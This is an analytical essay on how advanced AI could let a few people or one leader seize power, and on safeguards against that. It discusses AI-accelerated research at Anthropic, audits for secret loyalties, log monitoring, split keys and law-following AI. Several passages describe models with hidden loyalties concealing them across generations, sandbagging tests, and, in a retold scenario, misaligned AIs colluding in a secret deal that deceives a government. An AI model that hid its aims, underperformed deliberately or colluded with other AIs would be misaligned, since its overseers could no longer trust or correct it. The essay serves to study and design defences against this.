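An AI project depends most on its researchers and engineers, and there is now some evidence about how far AI can do their work. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a reason for this: public benchmarks measure what a model can do, but can't show how much it speeds up its developer's research.

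*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the 26% figure, which Anthropic measured itself and published in September 2026.

METR, an outside group, has since spent about 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved on the company's benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but considers that percentage very uncertain.

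Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes several weaknesses in these estimates. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers must take much on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions also leave the company deciding what outsiders may know about it.

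#### From faster progress to fewer people

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute and on how efficiently the software uses it. If compute growth has not sped up, the whole speed-up must come from software, which Cotra estimates must be improving two to three times as fast as before.

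Improving software takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only labour has increased faster than before, labour must have risen by the square of the 2- to 3-fold speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the present figure is about 10 times.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The agreement is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the polls were casual and Cotra's answer depends on how much labour matters. If labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute, her method would give an initial increase of roughly 3 to 5 times instead of 4 to 9.

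Whether staff can still restrain their leaders depends partly on whether their company has competitors. In 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave. Suppose that 60 people had stayed and that AI made each of them 12 times as productive. In theory, they could have done as much as 720 people without AI. A competitor with a full staff and equally good AI would still have left them far behind, so the threat would have kept much of its force. But if a government had merged all the competitors into one project, employees who left would have had nowhere else to work, and no competitor could have overtaken the project.

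The 60 would also have needed the right skills. No company can yet run without its researchers. The Indian Express reports that human researchers at Anthropic remain in control and mostly use AI as an assistant, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. McCandlish takes METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

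Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a reason to expect slower replacement. It argues that the tasks AI can complete in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. Naam's figures also come from AI companies. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google but little or none from Anthropic, which may partly explain why his conclusion sounds so different from METR's. Both can be right, since a model can improve quickly on tidy problems and remain unreliable at the messier parts of a job.

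The messier parts may include checking the AI's work. The Decoder reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Reviewers are also among the people most likely to notice tampering, so a company that cuts human review to save time could unintentionally remove a check on its leaders.

### Can a loyalty stay hidden?

Putting a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing would be very difficult at present. *AI-Enabled Coups* attributes this difficulty to the limits of current deception training, which takes a lot of technical work and produces crude results that are easy to discover. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them. These prove that a model can have a hidden aim, but not that the aim could survive years of retraining and determined auditing.

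According to the report, two changes are likely to help a plotter. AI systems could do the technical work, so he would need few human accomplices or none, and more capable systems could hide their aims better. The report acknowledges that the same progress could also improve detection, and it focuses mostly on the risk that auditors will have worse tools and access than the plotter. An auditor with last year's AI, no access to the training data and limited access to the model's internals could miss something that an auditor as well equipped as the plotter would find.

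Whoever commands today's systems can also shape the next ones, because today's systems will increasingly write the training code and produce the data. Suppose a hidden loyalty has to pass through five generations, and auditors have an independent 30% chance of finding it in each. The chance that it stays hidden throughout is 0.7^5, or about 17%. But if the auditors use each generation they approve to check the next, a loyalty they miss in the first generation can stay hidden in all the others, because the approved systems can conceal it. Its chance of staying hidden is then 70%. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests that auditing a long chain of models works well only if the auditors have tools from outside the chain.

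Advanced AI weakens rotation in office, one of the older protections against one-man rule. A Venetian minister lost his powers when he left office after six months, but someone who oversees AI training for six months could leave behind systems that still obey him. The committee could then rotate the post faithfully and still be under a former holder's control. A six-month term could cover several training runs, since Anthropic completed runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express.

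A member plotting against the others also has to trust the AI system. It might pretend to be loyal to him while serving its own ends, and he could hardly ask independent experts to check. This risk should deter a cautious person, but a reckless or frightened one might go ahead.

### Who gets the best system?

Companies need customers to pay for computing power, which gives them a reason to release their best models, and a competitor may release something similar within months. Exclusive access could therefore be too brief to matter. *AI-Enabled Coups* counters that a brief lead matters more as progress speeds up. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, outsiders are behind by nearly six months of progress at the old pace. If progress were ten times as fast, they would be two and a half years behind.

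Companies can already have AI systems that the public can't use, as Anthropic's unreleased models show. Ordinary employees used the best of these models and answered polls about it, so it wasn't reserved for a few executives. The report predicts that most employees will lose access once the systems become too dangerous for most staff to use and researchers no longer need them for their jobs. A chief executive might then insist on unmonitored access to save time or reduce legal liability, and an official could demand it for national security.

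Members of a controlling group might not notice that one of them had a better system. When Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote, nobody had to publish the capabilities of internal models. A model secretly loyal to one member could also do badly in tests on purpose, so that the others would think they all had the same tools.

### What happens inside a committee

In Boix and Svolik's model, the larger a leader's own share of power, the larger the fraction of his allies who must revolt to remove him. AI could increase his share by doing what his allies now do for him. Suppose he holds 30% of the power, six allies hold 5% each, and he needs at least 50% behind him to stay in office. If he replaces his allies one at a time with AI systems that obey only him, he gains 5% with each replacement.

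| Allies replaced | Leader's own share | Allies left | Allies who must revolt | Chance that enough do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 6 | 3 | 66% |
| 1 | 35% | 5 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 40% | 4 | 3 | 31% |
| 3 | 45% | 3 | 3 | 13% |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | Even both are too few | 0% |

The last column assumes that each remaining ally independently has a 50% chance of joining a revolt. Until a revolt becomes impossible, it takes three people, but each replacement leaves fewer people to recruit. As with Stalin's appointments, each replacement looks like ordinary administration. The allies are in the best position to object to the first one.

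A leader can use AI to replace an ally's work while the ally stays on the committee. A security chief might keep her seat and her vote while the leader's AI systems take over the work of her guards and analysts. The committee's votes would be the same as before, but she could no longer restrain the leader by threatening to withdraw her support.

The leader gains less if everyone automates. If all seven people acquire equally good systems that obey their owners, their shares of power and the number of allies needed for a revolt stay the same. But the members become less useful to one another. A member who supplies the engineers is safe from expulsion partly because nobody else can do the engineers' work. Once her colleagues' AI can do it, only the balance of force protects her, and small differences in strength can decide who gets expelled.

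AI also gives potential accomplices a reason to refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that after a successful coup, the leader could replace even his closest allies with AI. Dictators have usually needed their supporters after taking power, so they had some reason to keep rewarding them. A leader with a loyal AI workforce can promise almost anything but has no such reason to keep his word. Sensible people should therefore not help him, just as the weakest member of a group of three should not help expel the strongest. But AI may also mean that he needs much less help to seize power.

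### Less time to react

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. If the events of the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The larger problem is that people would not speed up with the technology. Living through that decade would be like living through the original century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

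A committee that meets every three months could easily act too late. In the earlier example of three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the strongest outgrew the other two combined in about four years when his power rose by 10% a year. At 10% a month, he would do so in four months. At the first quarterly meeting, his power would be 6.7, and the other two could still just about stop him with their combined 7. By the second, his power would be 8.9 and they could no longer stop him.

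Nothing observed so far is that fast. METR measured a doubling in the rate of benchmark gains, but this is weak evidence of how quickly one executive could gain power over another. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but this forecast relies on a short and heavily redacted record. CSET is more cautious, arguing that extreme acceleration may be hard either to detect or to rule out in advance.

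Warnings can already arrive late. Anthropic has committed to watching for signs that AI is dramatically accelerating its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it had already met it. A few months' disagreement about a definition is tolerable at today's pace, but at ten times the pace, those months would cover years' worth of developments.

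*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concludes that people can negotiate some power-sharing agreements only before an intelligence explosion begins, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. These agreements still have a commitment problem, because whoever wins will already know it when the time comes to comply.

### When AI strengthens the checks

AI could also make it much easier for members to watch one another. In the 1920s the men who were supposed to restrain Stalin's secretariat found its personnel lists too dull to read. An AI system could read every list, compare the appointments with earlier ones and show each member whose supporters were getting the jobs. It could do the same for budgets, access permissions and the logs of other AI systems. Even moderately better monitoring could help members a lot against a leader who gains power in small steps.

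AI advisers could also help members think further ahead. A good adviser would presumably have warned the weakest players in the laboratory games against alliances that exposed them to betrayal. But this benefit depends on who controls the adviser. Davidson describes a tactic from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which plotters call a meeting of senior officers, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and count on nobody objecting. If all committee members used the same AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell each of them privately that the others had already agreed.

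AI systems that refuse unlawful orders would replace some of the restraint that human staff now provide, and they might do it more reliably. A soldier who wants to refuse can't be sure that other soldiers will too. Copies of one AI model behave much alike, so if one refuses, most of the others probably will. This uniformity is dangerous if the model obeys unlawful orders, because there may be no units that resist.

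Refusal alone may also not be enough. Davidson told an interviewer that loyalty from 10% of AI systems could be enough for a plotter if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Many coups have succeeded partly because soldiers stayed in their barracks. But a system that acted against its commanders whenever it thought they had broken the law would also be alarming, especially because, as *AI-Enabled Coups* admits, it is unclear what AI should do when authorities disagree about the law.

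Law-following systems mainly protect against a member who can use them but can't retrain them. Someone who controls the training can remove the systems' refusals to break the law or add exceptions. A group that controls the government can also change the law, and a law-abiding system would then help it abuse everyone else.

Which effects are stronger depends largely on who has access to the best systems and who trains them. The table gives the outcome that seems most likely in each case. These outcomes are untested inferences from the arguments above.

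| Who has the best AI | Can members still remove a leader? | What can they see? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | Less and less, as his systems replace their people | Mostly what he shows them | One-man rule |
| All members use one system, but one of them controls its training | Apparently, but the system may side with him in a crisis | Whatever the system reports | One-man rule with little warning |
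| Each member has an equally capable and independent system | Probably, though they need one another less | Most of what the others do | Collusion or deadlock |
| Members, legislators and auditors all have comparable systems | Probably, and outsiders can help | Outsiders can see much of it too | Misuse by one of the many people with access |

AI companies don't yet fit neatly into any row. Many employees still use the same internal models as their leaders, so no executive has sole access to them, but the company that trains a model decides who else may examine it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. These staff depend on the company's permission, as METR's assessment did.

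Equal access to AI within the group does not protect people outside it. Five members with equally good systems could watch one another closely and still agree to use all five systems against their critics. They would no longer need to persuade police officers or analysts to take part, so officers and analysts could no longer protect the critics by refusing.

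## Which rules and technical safeguards could keep members in check?

Members who start with equal access to an AI system may not keep it, because one of them could retrain the system, give it private orders or copy its weights. Proposals for preventing this range from written rules to encryption that no member can undo alone. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, company leaders and American officials adopt three of the simplest rules for the committee that runs their merged project.

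### Three rules for a committee

The full committee must approve any change to the specification, which stops a member from rewriting it to put himself at the top. But the committee has 10 to 20 members. If approval must be unanimous, and each member has an independent 10% chance of refusing a sensible change, the change passes 35% of the time with ten members and 12% with twenty. Members would soon want an exception for small or urgent changes, and whoever decided what counted as small would gain considerable power.

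A system's behaviour also depends on its training, so someone who controls the training can make the system behave differently without changing the specification. The committee partly guards against this with a rule in the specification that tells AIs not to help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs. Once AI systems do most of the training work, a plotter needs their help, and a system that follows this rule will refuse. The rule doesn't help if the current system is already loyal to the plotter.

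Under the committee's chain of command, project leaders' instructions outrank those of other people in the project, and instructions the committee has formally approved outrank any single leader's. This stops a leader from overriding a decision the committee has already made, but it does little when the committee hasn't decided. If a leader tells the system to copy the weights to a new data centre and nobody has forbidden it, the order stands until the committee meets, and the system may have finished copying by then. A safer version would list actions, such as retraining or copying weights, that the system must refuse until the committee approves them.

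If a formal order needs only a simple majority, six of ten members could order the system to lock out the other four, even though all ten must agree to a new specification. Members in a minority are safe only if the specification protects their access and formal orders can't override it.

Finally, every member can read the logs of all use of the project's models, and so can the members' staff and AI assistants. Consumers' conversations are exempt, but consumers don't have the most powerful models. The rule is meant to stop anyone from getting superhuman help in a plot against the others. In the story, it works at least once. Before the 2028 election, the members support different candidates, and none of them can secretly ask the system for campaign advice. They agree to give both major parties the same access, partly on principle and partly because a member who objected might go to the press.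 The rule therefore works partly because of voters and courts outside the committee.

#### Who reads the logs?

Open logs protect members only if somebody reads them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what AI companies have published about their own monitoring. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts per thousand, so staff read at most about one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that its systems escalate between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 transcripts for review.

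These companies are mainly looking for misbehaving AI. A committee looking for a misbehaving colleague could narrow the search by having people read every request that touches training, access rights or another member. This would work far better than random sampling. If a plot took 20 conversations and people read one conversation in a million at random, they would have about a 0.002% chance of seeing any of it.

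Even then, AI would have to sort through most of the logs. If the system that writes the logs also summarises them, a hidden loyalty could corrupt both the logs and the summaries, so members would be wise to use a different developer's AI to read them. Logs also miss whatever happens on a stolen copy of the system. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends sharing information about who is using computing power, how much and for what, since a large unexplained use of chips may be easier to notice than a missing transcript.

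### How many members must approve?

Sign-off by everyone is the strictest form of k-of-n approval. To compare it with looser forms, suppose each of five members has an independent 10% chance of turning abusive, and an abuse goes ahead if at least k of them turn. For k = 3, there are ten ways to pick three abusive members, each with a chance of 0.1³ × 0.9², which gives 0.81%. The cases with four or five abusive members bring the total to about 0.9%. Separately, suppose each member has a 10% chance of blocking a necessary action, out of stubbornness or because nobody can reach them.

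In the last column, members no longer turn independently. Each still has a 10% chance of turning overall, but half of that chance comes from a single event, such as a war scare, that turns all five at once.

| Who must approve | Abuse succeeds (independent members) | Necessary action stalls (independent members) | Abuse succeeds (5% chance that all turn together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | 10% | 10% | 10% |
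| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

All the probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the pattern is still useful. If members are independent, requiring three approvals out of five makes both abuse and deadlock less likely than under a single controller. Requiring unanimity almost rules out abuse but often causes deadlock.

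The shared event removes most of the gain. Abuse under unanimity becomes 5,000 times more likely than before, and requiring a fourth or fifth approval now adds almost no protection, because the event turns all the members at once. A committee in this position should worry less about k and more about what its members have in common, such as an employer, a patron who appointed them or an AI adviser.

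The number of approvals required can also differ between actions. If any two of the five members can halt the system, a necessary halt fails only about 0.05% of the time, but two or more abusive members could halt it for bad reasons about 8% of the time. Stopping the system should require fewer approvals than changing it, because an unjustified halt usually does less damage than an unjustified retraining.

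#### Splitting a key

A vote restrains a member only if he can't act without it. One way to arrange this is to encrypt the model weights and split the key among the members, so that any k of them can rebuild it but fewer than k can learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key this way in 1979.

The method lets any two of three people recover a key because two points fix a straight line. Suppose the key is 5. A computer picks a random slope, here 3, which gives the line y = 5 + 3x. Anna receives the line's height at x = 1, which is 8. Ben receives the height at x = 2, which is 11, and Carla the height at x = 3, which is 14. Anna and Carla can together work out the slope, (14 − 8) / 2 = 3, and follow the line back to x = 0, where its height is the key, 5.

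Anna alone has one point, and lines through one point can cross x = 0 at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime, so that every possible key is equally likely to her. To require three people, the computer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-person rule needs a curve whose highest power of x is k − 1.

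In 2025, an association of professional cryptographers cancelled its online election because a trustee lost his part of the key needed to count the votes. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* explains that the key was split among three trustees and all three parts were required, which prevented any two trustees from colluding to decide the outcome or read votes. Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025) reports that the association decided to require only two of the three parts in future. If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing a key, the change would cut the risk of another failure from about 14% to 0.7%, but two dishonest trustees would now be enough to cheat. The association could hold another vote, but a group that lost the only key to its model weights might have to train the model again.

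Key-splitting has other limits when the key protects model weights. The computer that creates the key holds all of it, so whoever runs that computer could keep a copy. The holders can avoid this by generating their parts jointly, and they can also decrypt a file together without assembling the key in one place. But a model has to be decrypted to run, and the administrator of the machines might copy it then. The arrangement therefore depends on chips that prevent even the administrator from accessing the weights.

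The holders must also know what they are approving. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests computing a digital fingerprint of a model right after training and keeping it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, so members who compare fingerprints before they release a key can be confident that nobody has swapped the model since. This check would not catch a loyalty that someone trained into the model, because the loyalty would already be there when the fingerprint was computed.

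### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

Auditors can search a model for secret loyalties before anyone relies on it. The evidence so far suggests that such audits are useful but miss a lot. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including a secret loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then examined each model. It found the hidden behaviour about 37% of the time using ordinary conversation alone, and more than half the time with the best tools.

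The scoring was generous because the investigator could make up to ten guesses and needed only one to be right. Ordinary conversation also often failed to reveal some behaviours, including secret loyalty. The test models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model far weaker than today's best. A stronger model might hide its aims better, but auditors would have stronger investigators too, so we can't infer much from these percentages about how often future audits would succeed.

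Audits can also wrongly flag a model as secretly loyal. In one test in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the investigator knew whom a model might be loyal to and roughly what to look for. Human reviewers confirmed secretly loyal behaviour in 40% to 70% of the 20 conversations with each model trained to show it. But a small model that nobody had tampered with also gave loyal-looking answers to extreme prompts in 70% of its conversations.

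Passing an audit may prove little about a model's loyalty. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 20 has a secret loyalty, and that an audit detects half of those models but wrongly flags 5% of the others. A model that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being disloyal, down from 5% before the audit, while a model that fails has only about a one in three chance. Members who distrust one another could argue for months over a result like that, so they should agree beforehand whether a suspect model stays in use while they investigate.

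Better access should help auditors, and *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends letting them see the model's internals, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. It also recommends making loyalties harder to insert by having several people review all the code and giving different teams control of different stages of development. These human teams should stay in place even after AI could do the work. The report stresses that such security must hold against the most senior executives, who usually have the power to demand an exception.

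*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides the defences into four: securing the computers used for development, checking the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use on the assumption that it may be compromised. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for enough research without government help. They also think that current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf across many circumstances, which would leave some time to improve the defences.

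Auditors of a small group have the advantage of knowing whom to suspect. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, notes that a secret loyalty always favours somebody in particular, which gives defenders a place to start. It mentions a publicly available frontier model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In a group of five, auditors could give the model the same requests in each member's name and check whether any member gets better treatment. Comparing members would also reduce false alarms, since a model that simply flatters powerful people should flatter all five. This test would not catch a loyalty to someone outside the group, or one that appears only in rare conditions.

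### AI that refuses to help one member

Members could also train the system to refuse certain orders from any of them. One version, which lawyers have worked out in some detail, is law-following AI. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early essay on the idea, defines it as AI that rigorously obeys a set of human rules as though they applied to it as they would to a person. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue for designing AI agents this way because people would otherwise use them to commit crimes. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that before giving agents any official power, governments should verify that they obey the law even when told not to.

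A system like this would refuse to hack a colleague's accounts or help arrest her without legal grounds. But some of the most dangerous orders may be lawful. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a specification that tells AIs to obey the chief executive. He could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, probably without breaking the law. The specification therefore has to prohibit such actions even when they are lawful. *AI-Enabled Coups* proposes that AI systems should refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around a project's security, and that in private companies they should refuse to help executives weaken the board's oversight of them. In a controlling group, the equivalent would be refusing to help any member hide logs from the others or cut off their access.

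Such rules are hard to apply because innocent work can look like the work they forbid. Researchers who study secret loyalties have to create some, and a member who asks how to win over two colleagues before a vote is doing ordinary politics. A system that refused all such requests would annoy members so much that they would soon remove the rule. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests two compromises. The system can do the work and record it so that reviewers can later compare it with the person's official duties, or it can wait until several people approve. Review after the fact takes less effort and catches patterns that no single conversation reveals, but it may come too late. Waiting for approval seems better for anything that would be hard to undo, such as training a powerful model without safeguards.

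#### Who decides what a rule means?

Every set of rules leaves some cases unclear, and in a power struggle each side will claim that the rules support it. *AI-Enabled Coups* considers several ways an AI system could choose between these claims.

- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote the specification. The author might then have private intentions that no other reader could find in the text, and the system would act on them.
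- It could predict how an appointed committee would rule. If every powerful system deferred completely to that committee, the committee could seize power by issuing absurd rulings. Human courts don't have this power, because soldiers and officials would stop obeying a court that claimed to run the country.
- It could predict what such a committee would say in good faith and in its right mind. This is safer, but nobody has defined it precisely.
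- It could judge for itself what the text reasonably means, in which case an unforeseen loophole might be enough for a coup.

The report's firmest advice is to put a very large effort into testing systems against strange and controversial cases before anyone depends on them. A controlling group should start with disputes among its own members. For example, three members might say they have expelled the other two, who say the meeting was invalid. One cautious option is for the system to keep doing routine work under the last undisputed orders and refuse both sides anything irreversible. That would favour whichever side the existing arrangements suit, but it would give the members, and possibly a court, time to settle the dispute.

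### An AI that enforces the bargain

Even if an AI system refuses bad orders, members can still change the system later. A jointly designed enforcer would prevent this. In both endings of the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China replace their AI systems with Consensus-1, which the two countries' superintelligent systems design together.

In the slowdown ending, Consensus-1 puts enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. The two countries make chips that can run only treaty-abiding AI and that show when someone has tampered with them. They replace their old chips in stages and at the same pace, so neither gains an advantage by backing out halfway. They don't need to find every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run treaty-abiding AI, a government that wanted to attack the other would first have to defeat its own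 machines.

A system that enforced the members' agreement would, in principle, solve the commitment problem. Five members could promise one another permanent seats, and a member who later became stronger could not break that promise, because the system would act against him. The difficulty is making sure the system enforces what the members think they agreed to.

The scenario is pessimistic about that. In its other ending, the two designers are both misaligned and reach a compromise between their own aims, and Consensus-1 eventually kills nearly everyone. Even in the happier ending, the public treaty is a decoy. China's system, which secretly does not care about China, negotiates a private deal with the American system, and the treaty's enforcement mechanism also enforces that deal. The American government knows about this, but the Chinese government does not. In 2030 the AI systems on both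 sides help overthrow China's rulers.

China's leaders lost because they couldn't check their own negotiator. American diplomats told them that their AI was probably misaligned and offered tests, but the Chinese ran those tests with older models on data centres that the suspect system may have controlled. A committee member without a trustworthy AI of her own would be in the same position. She might sign a design that four colleagues' advisers had approved, with no way to find out what it really did.

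A working enforcer would also lock in mistakes. Members could not correct problems they had not foreseen, and if their bargain led to the abuse of people outside the group, nobody could later stop it. It would help to give the enforcer an expiry date or to limit it to a few things, such as access to logs and the rules for expelling a member. But an expiry date would weaken the protection, because a member who expects to be stronger by then can wait for the enforcer to expire.

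### Safeguards for a single government project

A project that absorbs its competitors needs these protections more than a company does, since nobody outside it has comparable AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* advises against such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. One reason is that outside auditors would know much less than the project about how to create and detect secret loyalties, while the project's own auditing systems might be disloyal. If governments centralise anyway, the report recommends partnerships with private companies over nationalisation, and oversight by courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries. It also recommends letting several organisations sell access to the project's systems.

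*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven safety features, based partly on interviews with experts, in case the United States centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. The feature most relevant to power-sharing is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse key decisions, such as training a new model or expanding a system's permissions. Owners can often amend the charters that give company boards their powers, whereas a President who wanted to override this board would have to break or change a law. The board's effectiveness would still depend largely on who could dismiss its members.

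Other features are meant to get bad news to the people who can act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff as well as leaders trigger an emergency pause, and would keep the team that measures risks separate from the people who manage them. Staff could raise objections through a representative who keeps them anonymous, and the project would have to resolve each objection rather than just record it. Another division would plan for emergencies, including an attempt by an insider to seize power.

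For urgent warnings, she suggests adapting CRITIC, a message system that American agencies have used since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 description, any government official could write a message, which would go to every recipient at once and take priority over other traffic. Simultaneous delivery would help with the coordination problem that Myerson describes. But only the National Security Agency could send the messages. In an AI project, whoever controlled that step could hold back a warning about himself, so it would be safer to let any of several people send one.

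### Who can change the safeguards?

*AI-Enabled Coups* acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of its recommended safeguards while seizing power, but it still expects them to help. This is partly because some can't be changed without another party's consent. For instance, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. A safeguard that takes researchers little time also gives a leader fewer excuses to drop it. And many people who would take power if it were easy may never try if the opportunity doesn't arise. The last reason seems the strongest, since it requires only that the safeguards be inconvenient to remove. It applies less to a member who fears his colleagues and thinks he has to act first.

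A committee also has to look for easier ways around its own rules. If changing the specification takes four of five members but replacing a member takes only three, three members can replace the other two with allies and change whatever they like. In the earlier illustration, this raises the chance of abuse from 0.05% to 0.9%. The real threshold for any safeguard is the smallest number of people who can change the membership, the voting software or the rule itself. Membership changes also weaken split keys, because a member who leaves still has her part. The others must re-encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy the old copies, or former members could eventually pool enough parts to decrypt an old copy.

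None of this restrains members who all agree to drop a safeguard. Only an outsider who controls something the group needs can do that. For example, the group could split the key to its training system into two halves, both required, then give one to a court and divide the other among its five members so that any four of them can use it. Even if all five colluded, they could not retrain the system without the court. They could still misuse the existing system, and a court without its own experts might approve whatever they asked for.

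The members would have to accept this limit on themselves, probably while they still needed the court's goodwill. The committee described by Kokotajlo and colleagues asks whether there should be safeguards against its own desire for power, but its members mostly avoid the question because they have more pressing concerns.

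## Is control by a few safer for everyone else than control by one or by many?

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the committee members wonder whether they could rewrite the specification to balance everyone's interests equally. They can't settle whether "everyone" means all humans, only Americans, or a compromise between the members' views, with equal weight for each member. Under that compromise, a person outside the committee would count only as much as the members cared about her.

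Outsiders can also do well under leaders who don't care about them, if those leaders need their support or want the same things. A political science theory of when this happens is fairly discouraging about groups of ten.

### Why leaders with few supporters pay them privately

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory in a 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The theory divides a country into nested groups. The selectorate is everyone who might have a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the people within it whose support the leader needs. A talk in Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* applies the same scheme to companies, where shareholders belong to the selectorate.

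A leader who wants to stay in office can buy support with private goods, such as cash or monopolies, which only his supporters receive, or with public goods, such as clean air or a free press, which benefit everyone. Private goods are a cheap way to reward ten supporters but an expensive way to reward ten million, so a leader who needs that many does better to spend the money on public goods.

The following simplified example uses formulas from Zeilberger's (2024) restatement of the model, *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*. A leader has a fixed budget and must satisfy W supporters. A unit of the public good costs p. Each supporter values g units of the public good and a private payment of z at √g + √z, so each additional unit of either adds less. A rival will offer the supporters the best mix that the budget allows, and the leader has to match it. In the best mix, the last dollar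 spent on either good adds the same satisfaction, which happens when p√g = W√z. The share of the budget spent on public goods is then W / (W + p).

In Zeilberger's numerical example, p is 200. The table uses the same price.

| People the leader must satisfy | Share of the budget spent on public goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 20 | 9% |
| 535 (the size of the US Congress) | 73% |
| 1 million | 99.98% |

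Going from one person to ten increases public spending almost tenfold, but 95% of the money still goes to the ten. A group of equals without a leader would divide the budget in much the same way. If six of the ten could decide alone, only those six would need satisfying, and the public share would drop to about 3%.

The result depends heavily on the price of public goods, p. If AI lowered p to 2, a group of ten would spend 83% of its budget on them, and even a leader with a single supporter would spend a third. But the group would only provide the public goods its own members wanted. They would want clean air because they breathe it too, but they may not need public schools or want newspapers that investigate them.

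The theory also explains why supporters of a bad leader stay loyal. A challenger can promise them more, but once he is in power he may choose different supporters. If the coalition has ten places and 10,000 people are eligible, an ordinary defector has a 0.1% chance of keeping a place. The current leader can therefore pay them less than the challenger offers and keep the difference. Zeilberger points out that this advantage shrinks if supporters feel equally insecure under the current leader, who then has to pay them more. Members may tolerate purges of their colleagues because the survivors are better paid.

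In the full model, even a leader with a tiny coalition has some reason to build roads and schools, because they make people more productive and he can tax what they produce. Advanced AI could remove that reason. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that governments may come to live on revenue from the AI sector, much as some autocracies live on oil. The fixed budget in the simplified example describes a government like that, whose income stays the same however badly it treats the public.

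### How good is the evidence for the theory?

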